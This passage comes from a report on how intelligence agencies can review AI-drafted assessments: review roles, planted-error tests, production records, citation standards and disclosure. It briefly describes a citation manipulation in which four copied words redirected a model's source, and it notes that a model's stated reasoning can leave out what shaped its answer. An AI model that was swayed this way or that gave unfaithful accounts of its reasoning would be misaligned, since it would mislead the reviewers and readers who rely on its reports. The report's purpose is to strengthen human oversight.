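Displayed sources have the best evidence as a remedy for text, and they cost little. They also make the claim-by-claim check faster.

The evidence for having reviewers form their own judgment before reading the draft is weaker, but the rationale is good. A reviewer who has already written "exercise or dredging, can't tell yet" will notice if the draft mentions only the exercise, so this remedy could reduce omissions, which training did not. To do this quickly for a key judgment, the reviewer could read the two or three most important reports and write down a probability and the main reason for it. The reviewer may then defend this first answer and reject a better one in the draft, so they should treat a disagreement as a reason to reread the evidence, not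 as proof that the model is wrong.

Forced pauses seem less promising. A two-minute pause at each of a draft's 40 claims would take 80 minutes, enough time to check 13 citations properly at six minutes each. A pause could still be worthwhile if the reviewer has to do something during it, such as write down the strongest objection. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

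The effect of describing an adviser's reliability depends on the reader. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser, AI or human, as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group from the public. Trained readers may therefore make better use of a reliability statement, if it is accurate.

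Training should include practice on realistic drafts. Kamali and colleagues report that text-only checklists without examples or feedback did not significantly improve people's ability to detect fake images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI support when they are trained in AI literacy. But the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of such training and still followed many planted errors, so trained reviewers should still be required to check drafts.

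The pilot study gives little reason to expect that reviewers will find more errors if their names are on a document. Accountability is still worth having for other reasons, such as knowing whom to ask when something goes wrong.

### How far the findings apply to analysts

The experiments may underestimate the problem for analysts in some ways. The students in Skitka's experiment could check the aid by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate, yet they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. An analyst may need a day to check one judgment, and may have nothing reliable to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

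Planted errors were also common in the medical studies. In one, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and in another, three of six cases were flawed. Today's models are much better than ChatGPT-4o, so real errors should be rarer, and rare errors can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has read 50 good drafts has reason to trust the next one and will probably read it less closely.

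In other ways, the experiments may exaggerate the problem. The online participants in Kim's study earned $3.75 for answering trivia questions that the researchers chose because few people knew the answers. Analysts have more at stake, often have more time, and may have followed a country for years. The cardiologists' success suggests that such people can supervise a model well when they can see the evidence themselves.

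The biggest difference is that analysts often never learn whether they were right, whereas a pilot soon finds out if an engine is really on fire and a biopsy can check a radiologist's reading. If the food ministry diverts its ships and the port closes, the paper will look correct even if the reason for the closure was dredging. If the port stays open, the paper will look wrong, though the navy may have planned an exercise and then cancelled it. Either way, the reviewer learns little about the model's errors or their own. At West Midlands Police, where confirmation bias also played a part, the false match came to light only because outsiders asked about it.

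Analysts can get some of this feedback by practising on old questions whose answers are now known. A model's training data may include the outcome of a past event, so a fixed draft containing known errors is better than a newly generated one. Scores should cover both the errors a reviewer catches and the correct judgments the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well by rejecting half the draft.

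Experiments with a fixed question also cannot show how a model influences the choice of question. A research professor at the US National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that generative AI shapes how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. The article also warned that confident prose may lead analysts to give the output too much weight, and that junior analysts may lose the discussions with mentors in which they learn judgment. This is a practitioner's argument without measurements, but it is plausible. If a model turns "Will the port be open?" into "Will the navy hold an exercise?", a reviewer can check every sentence of the answer and still not notice that it omits other reasons the port might close, such as dredging.

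For a key judgment, a reviewer could therefore work in this order:

1. Read the original request, before the draft, and write down what the reader needs to decide.
2. Read the most important reports and write down a provisional answer, a probability and one alternative.
3. Read the draft and note where it differs from that answer, including anything it leaves out.
4. Open the passages behind each difference, and change the draft only where the evidence supports the change.

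In the Port Selin case, the second step might produce "exercise 60 percent, dredging possible". If the draft gives 75 percent and cites a naval warning to shipping that the reviewer had not seen, the reviewer should open the warning and, if it is genuine, accept the higher figure. If the draft gives 75 percent without new evidence and does not mention dredging, the reviewer should send it back.

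## Organising the review and correcting errors after release

Even a careful reviewer will miss some errors. An agency can catch more of them by giving reviewers different questions and by withholding the model's conclusion from some reviewers until they have reached their own. Adding readers is not enough. Several people at West Midlands Police handled the claim about the West Ham match, but none looked it up.

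### Five roles in a review

| Role | What this person does | Port Selin example | Risk if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable author | Reads the cited sources, reaches a conclusion and answers for every sentence, including those the model drafted | Can explain why an exercise is more likely than dredging | Nobody can defend or correct the reasoning |
| Source checker | Compares the claims with their sources | Finds that a notice stops pilots' leave but does not close the port | Invented sources and unsupported citations reach the reader |
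| Subject reviewer | Answers the question from the main reports before seeing the model's conclusion | Writes "exercise 60 percent, dredging possible" | The paper leaves out evidence or another explanation |
| Challenger | Tries to prove the key judgments wrong | Phones the dredging company | The paper depends on an assumption nobody tested |
| Release authority | Confirms that the others did their work, and can refuse to release the paper | Holds the paper until the company replies, or has the author state the doubt | An unfinished draft goes out |

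The subject reviewer can start at the same time as the author, because they need only the original request and the main reports. If a model chose those reports, the reviewer should also run their own search. The challenger should wait for the source checker to finish, to avoid wasting time arguing against claims that have no source. Any edit made after these checks should go back to the author, since late edits helped strip the caveats from the British dossier on Iraq.

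A small office can combine roles, such as source checker and release authority, but the author should not check their own sources or release their own paper.

When time is short, the separate challenger is usually the first role to drop. The subject reviewer can write down the strongest objection instead, although people tend to argue weakly against an answer they have just reached. The next way to save time is to check only the claims behind the key judgments. Checking five claims at six minutes each takes half an hour, but a false detail elsewhere may get through. After that, the subject reviewer can skip the separate reading and go straight to the draft, with the key judgments removed, but is then more likely to overlook whatever the draft leaves out.

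If only ten minutes remain, the author and the release authority can send the original report with a note that nobody has checked it. Both roles should stay in every case because they take little time and nobody is responsible for the paper without them.

A review step skipped before release should normally be completed afterwards. ICD 206 allows 30 days to add the sources to a paper released in an emergency, but if someone is already acting on a key judgment, the skipped checks should happen the same day.

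### How far reviewers agree on the standards

ODNI grades finished papers against the ICD 203 tradecraft standards, mostly on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether raters using this scale separately give the same paper similar scores. Their 15 raters had experience of marking essays and either held or were working towards a research degree. After two hours of training, they spent four days scoring 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems.

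The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. It runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

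Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's generosity. If a single rater has reliability r, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For three raters at 0.366 each, that gives 1.098 / 1.732, or 0.63, close to the measured 0.61. By the same formula, the third rater adds about 0.10 and the tenth only about 0.01.

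Marcoci and colleagues advise having at least three raters score each paper separately before comparing results. They left open whether discussing disagreements first would work better than simply averaging the scores. An agency that can't spare three raters for every paper could use three for a sample of papers and treat any single rater's score as a rough opinion.

It can also stop scoring things that don't matter. Dropping the standard on visuals raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

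The raters were not intelligence officers, and the reports contained everything needed to solve the problem. Experienced evaluators might agree more often, but real papers are harder to judge. Agreement among raters also does not establish accuracy. The scale's "makes accurate judgments" item recorded only whether a judgment was unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, so a clear but false judgment could earn full marks.

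The raters' complaints matter most for AI drafts. One said the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", and another described a report that scored very well without addressing the question. A third objected that a bare probability earned a "fair", while adding a wrong explanation could lose marks. A language model can easily produce headings, alternatives and probabilities, so a high score is probably weaker evidence of quality for an AI draft than for a paper someone wrote unaided.

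### Structured techniques

Intelligence services also teach structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make analysts think more carefully. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The most likely explanation is the one with the least evidence against it.

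Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 British analysts, most of them early in their careers. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. All the analysts then had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda, which had a probability of 46 percent by Bayes' theorem. The largest tribe, the Dengo, had a probability of only 31 percent.

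Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda (36 percent), compared with 8 of the 24 who did not (33 percent). Guessing would have given 25 percent. One reason may be that ACH has no step for base rates, which here were the tribes' shares of the population. In the ACH group, 12 percent used them, compared with 52 percent of the others.

The trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, and only one scored the evidence consistently. Nine reached conclusions that did not match their own tables.

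ACH did encourage some good habits. In the trained group, 23 analysts identified all 12 pieces of evidence, compared with 17 in the other group. Fifteen of the trained analysts tested how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one in the other group. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a puzzle with exact probabilities suits Bayes' theorem better than ACH. Dhami and colleagues reply that because real problems are messier, there is no reason to expect ACH to do better on them.

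*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) extends a critique they published with Chang and Berdini earlier that year. They argue that structured techniques look standardised but leave many choices to the analyst. For example, an analyst might take "consistent" to mean that the evidence would be likely if the explanation were true, or that the explanation is likely given the evidence. Each choice adds random variation, which the critics call noise.

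They also object that the techniques treat bias as if it had only one direction. A warning against overconfidence can make a cautious analyst even vaguer, and Canadian analysts already expressed more doubt than their record justified.

Heuer doubted that ACH needed experimental testing. In a 2010 online discussion that Mandel and Tetlock quote, he said that if a test did not replicate exactly how agencies use the method, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment". He was right that laboratory tasks differ from real work, but that is a reason to test the technique on real work. RAND, a US research organisation, found that intelligence agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques improved their analysis, and suggested regular reviews of finished papers to see which techniques helped.

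Until agencies have better evidence, they can keep ACH's list of explanations, list of evidence and test of assumptions, which seemed useful, but they have less reason to rely on its final score. A better way to combine opinions is to have several people estimate the probabilities separately, adjust each set to add up to 100 percent, and average them. If a reviewer gives an exercise 60 percent, dredging 40 and everything else 20, the total is 120, so the simplest adjustment is to divide each figure by 1.2, which gives 50, 33 and 17. Mandel and Tetlock report that a more sophisticated version of this method substantially improved analysts' accuracy.

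### Red teams and devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against a judgment. A red team is a group that does this or works through the problem as an adversary would. The 2004 intelligence reform act calls for red-team analysis. The idea is sensible, but the evidence described here is indirect.

Dhami and colleagues summarise an experiment with nine three-person groups of students, all using a shared version of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, but the bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few to measure the effect reliably, but the result is a reason to choose a challenger who doubts the judgment over one who only pretends to.

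A 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston supports asking people to consider the opposite. People became less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. At Port Selin, the challenger could ask, "If the same official had said that pilots were free to take leave, would we have believed it?" If the answer is no, the author is trusting the official only because the remark fits the theory about the navy.

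The challenger should report what they checked as well as what they argued. Everyone soon learns to ignore an objection that is routinely raised against every paper, but a check such as a phone call to the dredging company might settle the question.

### When a model fills in the technique

A model can complete an ACH table in seconds, and in some ways may do it better than a person. It can include every document, apply one definition of "consistent" throughout, and pass the base rates to a program that calculates the probabilities correctly. Few of the trained British analysts scored the evidence consistently or used the base rates.

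But a technique is also supposed to change how the analyst thinks, and reading a finished table may not do that. For example, the pilots' leave ban is consistent with both a naval exercise and dredging, so it does not help distinguish them. An analyst who fills in that row may notice this and look for better evidence, while one who receives 12 completed rows may see only that "exercise" has the best score. This is an inference, because the experiment with British analysts did not include tables completed by a model, but even people who had filled in their own tables often ignored the result.

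The author can keep more of the benefit by filling in the rows for the two or three most important pieces of evidence before seeing the model's version. Where the author's rows differ from the model's, the author should find out why. Someone should then remove the most important piece of evidence and ask the author how the conclusion changes. If the author can't answer without asking the model, the table should not appear in the paper as evidence of rigour.

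### Models as reviewers

A model can also review a draft. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, tested this on reports from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good report and turned the answers into a checklist. In their structured method, a model breaks each checklist question into specific checks for the report in hand, gives a quick overall rating, and then combines the two. They compared this method with a simple prompt that used the same checklist.

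They planted defects in 44 good reports to see what each approach missed. In some, they kept the conclusion but removed the reasons for it.

| Method | Clearly identified | Partly identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured method | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Simple prompt | 16 | 15 | 13 |

In a separate test, scores from the structured method correlated at about 0.6 with experts' scores when it ran on the better models, such as GPT-4.1, so they accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation in the experts' scores. With one small open model, the correlation was below 0.4, which matters to agencies that can run only small models on their secure networks. Scores from the simple prompt often had a similar correlation with experts' scores but were too high, so a rule such as "release anything that scores four out of five" would have released too many weak reports.

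These models are well behind today's, which would probably do better. Even with the older models, one typical report took about three minutes and cost four cents, while managers in the researchers' own company spent more than 30 minutes on feedback.

The experiment also illustrates the risk of using one model to evaluate another's work. Three experts scored the structured method's comments at 3.67 out of 5 for accuracy and the simple prompt's at 4.00. One expert complained that the structured method's comments overstated minor issues. A model acting as judge gave them 4.41 and 4.15 respectively, scoring both higher than the experts did and ranking them in the opposite order.

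A model might be too lenient towards machine-written text, especially its own. The scores in this study don't show whether this is true, because the judge was harsher than the experts on a different question, whether the comments would help novices. An agency can test its own model by planting the same errors in a draft the model wrote and a paper a person wrote, hiding who wrote each, and counting how many errors the model misses in each.

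The CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards is reasonable if the AI produces a list of things to fix, such as a missing caveat. A model should not certify the paper, because a draft can meet the standards in form alone. Defense One reports that the agency wants to use several AI vendors so that no single company can constrain it. That would also let one company's model check a draft written by another's.

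### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers catches 70 percent of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 errors that the first missed, leaving nine in the draft.

Suppose both reviewers find the same kinds of error difficult, and the second catches only 20 percent of what the first missed. That is 6 of the 30, so 24 errors get through. The second reviewer could still have an overall catch rate of 70 percent, by finding 64 of the 70 errors that the first had already caught. An agency that looked only at each reviewer's own rate would think them equally good and would not notice that the second was adding very little.

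Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. They were trained on the same data, so they will tend to accept the same false claims and overlook the same missing explanations. If they always made identical mistakes, 30 errors would get through, as many as with one copy. Giving the second copy different instructions may help, especially if it has a different task, such as searching for contrary evidence. A model from another company should help more, although different companies' models share some errors too.

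A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. A person who catches only half of all errors, but whose misses are independent of the model's, would leave 15 of the 100, compared with 24 for a second copy of the model. Two analysts who trained together and read the same reports may likewise share a blind spot that someone from another office would not have.

### Measuring a review with planted errors

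An agency can measure its own rates by planting known errors. Okada and colleagues offer a good procedure. They started with reports that both analysts and a model had rated highly, altered only the relevant passages, and wrote down the comment a good reviewer should make. They then checked that each type of defect lowered the related scores, by about one point out of five, and left the unrelated ones almost unchanged. Without that check, an agency couldn't tell whether reviewers had noticed the defect or only that the altered text read oddly.

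For assessments, the test could work like this:

1. A test manager takes a paper that has already passed a full review and plants several errors in a copy. They should include an invented source, a citation that is weaker than its claim, a likelihood term that is too strong, and a missing alternative.
2. Each reviewer works alone on the copy, in the usual time and with the usual tools.
3. The manager logs which errors each reviewer caught, which sound passages they wrongly changed, and how long they took.
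4. The manager works out what share of the errors missed by the first reviewer the second one caught.
5. The manager tells the reviewers what they missed, and destroys the copy or marks every page as a test.

The fourth step produces the figure needed to decide whether a second reviewer is worth having. The last step matters because a planted error that escapes into a real paper is as harmful as any other error. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which papers are tests, so the release authority needs a list of the test copies.

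Small tests give only rough estimates. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 percent. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 percent. To get a larger sample, an office can combine results from several months, as long as it does not change the model or the procedure during that time.

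A second measure compares the errors that two reviewers find in the same real draft. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. This estimate assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same errors, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Using two copies of one model as the reviewers could therefore make a bad draft look almost error-free.

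### Correcting a released paper

Some errors will get through any review. What the agency should do about one depends on how much of the paper relied on it.

| What the agency finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A wrong page number or a misspelled name that affects no judgment | Correct the paper and note the change |
| A false claim, but the key judgment still has enough support | Issue a correction that identifies the remaining evidence |
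| An error that changes a key judgment or its probability | Contact readers directly and reissue the paper with the new judgment first |
| A key judgment with no support left, or so many false sources that nobody can tell what the paper rests on | Withdraw the paper |

In the second case, the author should redo the reasoning without the false claim, and someone else should check the result. It isn't enough to state that the conclusions stand, as the US health department did about its report on children's health.

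A forecast that turns out wrong does not by itself justify any of these steps. If a paper gave the naval exercise a 75 percent chance and the navy stayed in port, the office should record the result and leave the paper unchanged, unless the review finds a fault in the evidence or reasoning.

The agency should first tell the people who may still act on the error. If the food ministry is about to divert two ships, someone should phone the ministry before the corrected text is ready. The agency should then notify everyone else who received the paper, officials who only heard it in a briefing, and partner services that may have passed it on. The notice should give the old statement, the new one and the effect on the key judgments. Replacing the old file without a notice will not alert someone who printed the paper or remembers its conclusion.

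Next, the agency has to find later papers that repeated the error. Those that cite the faulty paper are easy to find by searching endnotes for its title or number. Others may have copied the claim without citing it, so the search should also cover distinctive details, such as "closed every March for four years". A language model can help by finding paraphrases that a text search would miss. Each affected paper then needs the same search, because other papers may have built on it, as analysts on Iraq built new estimates on old ones.

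If a faulty paper remains in the files that the model searches, the model may repeat the error in a later draft and cite the paper as its source. The agency should also remove the paper and any saved summaries of it from those files, and keep a copy marked "withdrawn" in the archive so that investigators can see what readers saw.

### The CIA's withdrawal of old reports

In February 2026, the CIA retracted or revised 19 products for poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence, a rare public example of large-scale correction. The agency did not attribute any of the problems to AI. The three products it released, with redactions, dated from January 2015, July 2020 and October 2021.

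According to the CIA, the President's Intelligence Advisory Board identified the 19 reports after independently reviewing hundreds from the past decade. An internal review led by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed that they fell short. The director, John Ratcliffe, said there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the agency's work.

The argument for withdrawing a biased report is that it can mislead readers for years, and that readers have no reason to trust an agency's remaining reports if it never withdraws any. The CIA also used two stages of review and published three of the products, so outsiders could judge part of the decision.

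But the process was weak protection against the fault it was meant to correct, because the board advises the president and Ellis works for Ratcliffe. The announcement described the three released products as departing from "the President's expectations" of independence. Byman called for close scrutiny of the decision, but that is difficult because the announcement did not identify the faulty passages, distinguish the retracted products from the revised ones, or mention later papers that might have relied on them.

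The research on rating suggests a fairer test for such cases. The agency could mix the disputed papers with others from the same years that drew no complaints, and have at least three career evaluators score them all separately without knowing which were disputed. If the disputed papers did not score clearly worse, the agency would have little basis for singling them out. If they did, it could publish the scores and the faulty passages, redacted where necessary.

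## Recording the model's part and telling the decision maker

When someone finds an error in a released paper, the agency has to find its source. West Midlands Police needed more than five weeks to trace the false West Ham match to a single search by one staff member. An agency that keeps a record while it drafts can trace an error in minutes. It can also use the record to tell readers what a model did and what people checked.

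### Keeping a production record

A production record is a file on how people and software made a particular paper. It should start with the first request to the model, because people forget what they typed and which answers they discarded. It should contain:

- **The model and its version**, with the date of each session. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the new version may answer the same request differently.
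- **The instructions**, including any standing ones built into the tool. A late request such as "make the main judgment firmer" can change a paper more than the original request did.
- **The documents supplied**, in the exact form the model received them, with a note of any file the tool could not open.
- **The searches**, with the words used and the results the tool opened.
- **A claims table** that links each key claim to a passage in a source.
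- **The human changes.** The simplest method is to save the model's first draft untouched, so that software can compare it with the final text.
- **The checks**, with who did each one, when, and what they found.

The U.S. Army memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) gives much of this work to system and application owners, who must capture inputs, outputs and iterations and identify which parts count as records. The memorandum deals with records law, privacy and freedom of information, but a reviewer can use the same files. Giving system owners this duty makes sense because software can log every prompt automatically. People still have to fill in the claims table and record the checks.

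Three rows of the claims table for the Port Selin paper might look like this:

| Final text | Source passage | Model's draft and the author's change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harbour official told the embassy on 3 March that pilots may not take leave between 10 and 20 March. | Embassy report, 3 March, paragraph 2: "no leave for pilots from the 10th to the 20th" | The draft had "the harbour authority announced". The author changed this to one official. | Okoro opened the report on 4 March. Nobody has confirmed how the official knew. |
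| The harbour closed in March 2023 and March 2024, and the navy restricted traffic in March 2025. | Shipping report A, page 3; shipping report B, page 1 | The draft had "closed every March for four years" and cited a third report. The author corrected the claim and removed the third report, which copied report A. | Okoro compared all three reports on 4 March. |
| The navy will probably hold an exercise off the port between 10 and 20 March (about 60 percent). | None. The author inferred this from the two rows above. | The draft gave 75 percent and did not mention dredging. The author lowered the figure and added dredging as an alternative. | Lind wrote "60 percent" on 4 March before reading the draft. Haddad phoned the dredging company on 5 March and is waiting for a reply. |

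The third row matters most because it covers the key judgment, which appears in no source. It also shows an unfinished check. The release authority should be suspicious if the record for a hurried paper shows every check as complete.

The agency's logs won't show an analyst's use of an unauthorised chatbot, so the analyst should also have to state where each part of the text came from. People can also fill in a claims table after writing the paper to make it look well researched, though automatic time stamps make that harder to hide.

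### Why a model's explanation is not a record

Asking the model how it reached its conclusion does not replace the log, because the model generates its answer as new text, the same way it generated the draft. The answer may be accurate, but it does not come from a stored history of the model's calculations.

Suppose the model replies that it "considered naval notices, labour disputes and dredging contracts", but the software's log contains only one search, for "naval exercise Port Selin". The model may have taken dredging into account without searching for it. But a reviewer needs to know that it never looked for evidence of dredging, and the log shows this.

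Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is worth keeping because it can expose a wrong assumption, but it can leave out something that influenced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan got a model to change its citation by copying four words of its answer into an unrelated passage. If asked to justify the new citation, the model would probably have written something sensible about the passage without mentioning the four words. Reviewers should therefore treat written reasoning as a list of things to check.

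### What signed file metadata can prove

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. The software that creates or edits the file adds statements recording, for example, that a model generated an image. It also calculates a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the content, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key.

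A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed this history and that the signed content has not changed since. A trusted time stamp can prove that the file existed by a certain time. This would help the food ministry tell the real Port Selin paper from a forgery or an altered copy.

The signature does not prove that the statements are true or complete. If an analyst copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a word processor, the signed history may begin with the word processor and omit the model. A missing history doesn't prove anything, since many programs do not create one, and retyping the text or taking a screenshot removes it. A paper with a perfect signed history could also still cite a football match that never took place. Agencies can use signed metadata to seal the finished paper and its production record, but they still need the record and the checks.

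### How US agencies must cite AI

US intelligence agencies have had rules for citing AI since 2 December 2024, when ODNI issued a new version of Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01. The standard applies the general sourcing rules of ICD 206 to public information, commercial data and the open-source intelligence derived from them. The previous version dated from 2017 and was not public, according to Federal News Network. It did not mention AI, according to a guide by Pangea Research.

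The standard treats an AI tool as a source. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, so it includes image recognition as well as chatbots. According to a practitioner's checklist by Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, analysts should document the tool's name, the model version and relevant parameters, where the training data came from, and how well the tool performs. Pangea Research compares this to describing a human source, with training data in place of the person's access and the accuracy rate in place of their reliability.

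Each citation also needs a source descriptor, which the standard defines as a short account of "factors that affect or indicate the quality or credibility of a single source". Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for generative AI. The example names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic.

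The example is easy to copy, but it doesn't meet the definition, because a reader learns what someone asked for but not whether the answer was any good. The prompt also makes a common fault more likely, since a model told to cite a particular magazine may write the text first and then look for matching articles. A better descriptor would add a sentence such as "An analyst opened the four articles cited and found that three support the text."

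Other parts of the standard also help with AI drafts:

- If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed.
- ICD 206's one-year rule for keeping changeable sources also applies. A chatbot's answer can change from one session to the next, so it is sensible to keep it under this rule.
- A full analytic paper needs a description of each source's quality, while a daily media summary mainly needs to identify where each item came from.
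- Agencies should limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, as MeriTalk reports. A chatbot's answer that nobody has checked seems to fit that description.

The standard works best when a model supplies a finding. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, told GovCIO Media & Research (*IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*) that agencies could use it to cite a model's inferences, judgments or scores and how the model produced them. It is less clear what to do when a model turns an analyst's notes into prose. The model is then not the source of any claim, so it is not obvious which sentence should cite it. Pangea Research thinks an analyst who works parts of an AI summary into a finished paper should tell the reader, but does not suggest how much use would require disclosure.

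The standard's scope is also unclear. Bob Wilkinson, who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that it applies to all-source analysis across the intelligence community. But its title refers only to public, commercial and open-source information, so a model's summary of only secret reports may fall outside it. Some of the required details may be impossible to supply. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their full training data, and an accuracy rate means more for a tool that counts aircraft than for one that writes an argument.

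ODNI acknowledges in the standard that new technologies may not fit its categories. Jason Barrett, who leads the intelligence community's open-source work, told GovCIO Media & Research that the standard was the first of several updates and that ODNI welcomed input.

### What senior officials asked for

A minister is unlikely to read an endnote about a model, though it may satisfy an auditor. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what senior readers need instead. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

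The seven-month study ended in January 2024. The researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise about election security in which 16 senior officials discussed decisions based on invented outputs from a machine-learning classifier.

The study's full text, *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, reports that the 16 officials questioned the AI findings much more closely than they would normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, but only a minority asked for technical details such as how the developers had trained the model. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They would let an AI finding start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on it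 alone.

Officials who understood the technology led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

The analysts and staff generally thought most finished papers need only a statement that AI played a part, because the analyst is responsible for evaluating the tool. They did not think every use needed a label. Too much detail about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources.

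Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. PHIA should write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling readers about its use.
2. Papers should come in layers, with a plain-language assessment for everyone and technical detail on request.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
4. Decision-makers and their staff should get basic briefings on AI and how agencies test it.
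5. Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI findings.
6. The government should accredit AI systems against minimum requirements, while each organisation tests whether a system suits a particular problem.

The layered approach suits AI drafts because the production record already contains the lower layers. Another of the study's proposals is harder to apply. Analysts would reduce a tool's technical measures to accuracy and consistency, and then to one confidence rating that feeds into the likelihood terms and the statement of analytic confidence. This could work for a classifier with a known error rate. But in a drafted paper, one judgment may have solid support while the next has none, and a single rating would hide the difference.

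The exercise was also small, had no comparison group, and involved officials who knew researchers were watching. It is still useful evidence of what senior officials ask when they know AI was involved, but it does not show whether knowing this helps them find mistakes.

### What disclosure does to readers

The experiments on disclosure seem to contradict each other. In one, telling people that AI wrote a message made almost no difference, while in others it clearly reduced trust.

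In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans in July 2024 and analysed the answers of the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told a random third of participants that the author was an expert AI model, told another third that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

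The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Those labelled as AI-written had an effect 0.11 points larger than the unlabelled ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger. If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the "human expert" label, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Older participants were an exception, with a gap of about 3 points between the two labels.

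Participants who were told that AI wrote the message judged it about as accurate as the other participants did and were about as willing to share it, even though nearly 95 percent of them believed the label.

However, the researchers corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people notice errors. Calling the model an "expert" may also have made it more convincing than a plain label would have.

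Other studies have found that labels do reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, and people can rate an argument as less persuasive but still change their minds because of it.

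In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person or organisation that discloses it. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, and found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. According to a summary by the company Datbot, trust fell by 18 percent when investors learned that AI had helped to create a company's advertisement, and by 20 percent when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it.

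Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy: people saw using AI as a less proper way to do the work. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss. Keeping quiet is also risky. According to the University of Arizona's account, the findings suggest that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their use of AI.

These results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues. A minister could believe a labelled paper as readily as an unlabelled one and still think less of the analyst who wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises a study by Rae in which readers trusted the text equally but saw writers who had used AI as less qualified and as having made less effort. That would be a poor outcome for an agency, since disclosure would harm its analysts' reputations without making its readers more careful.

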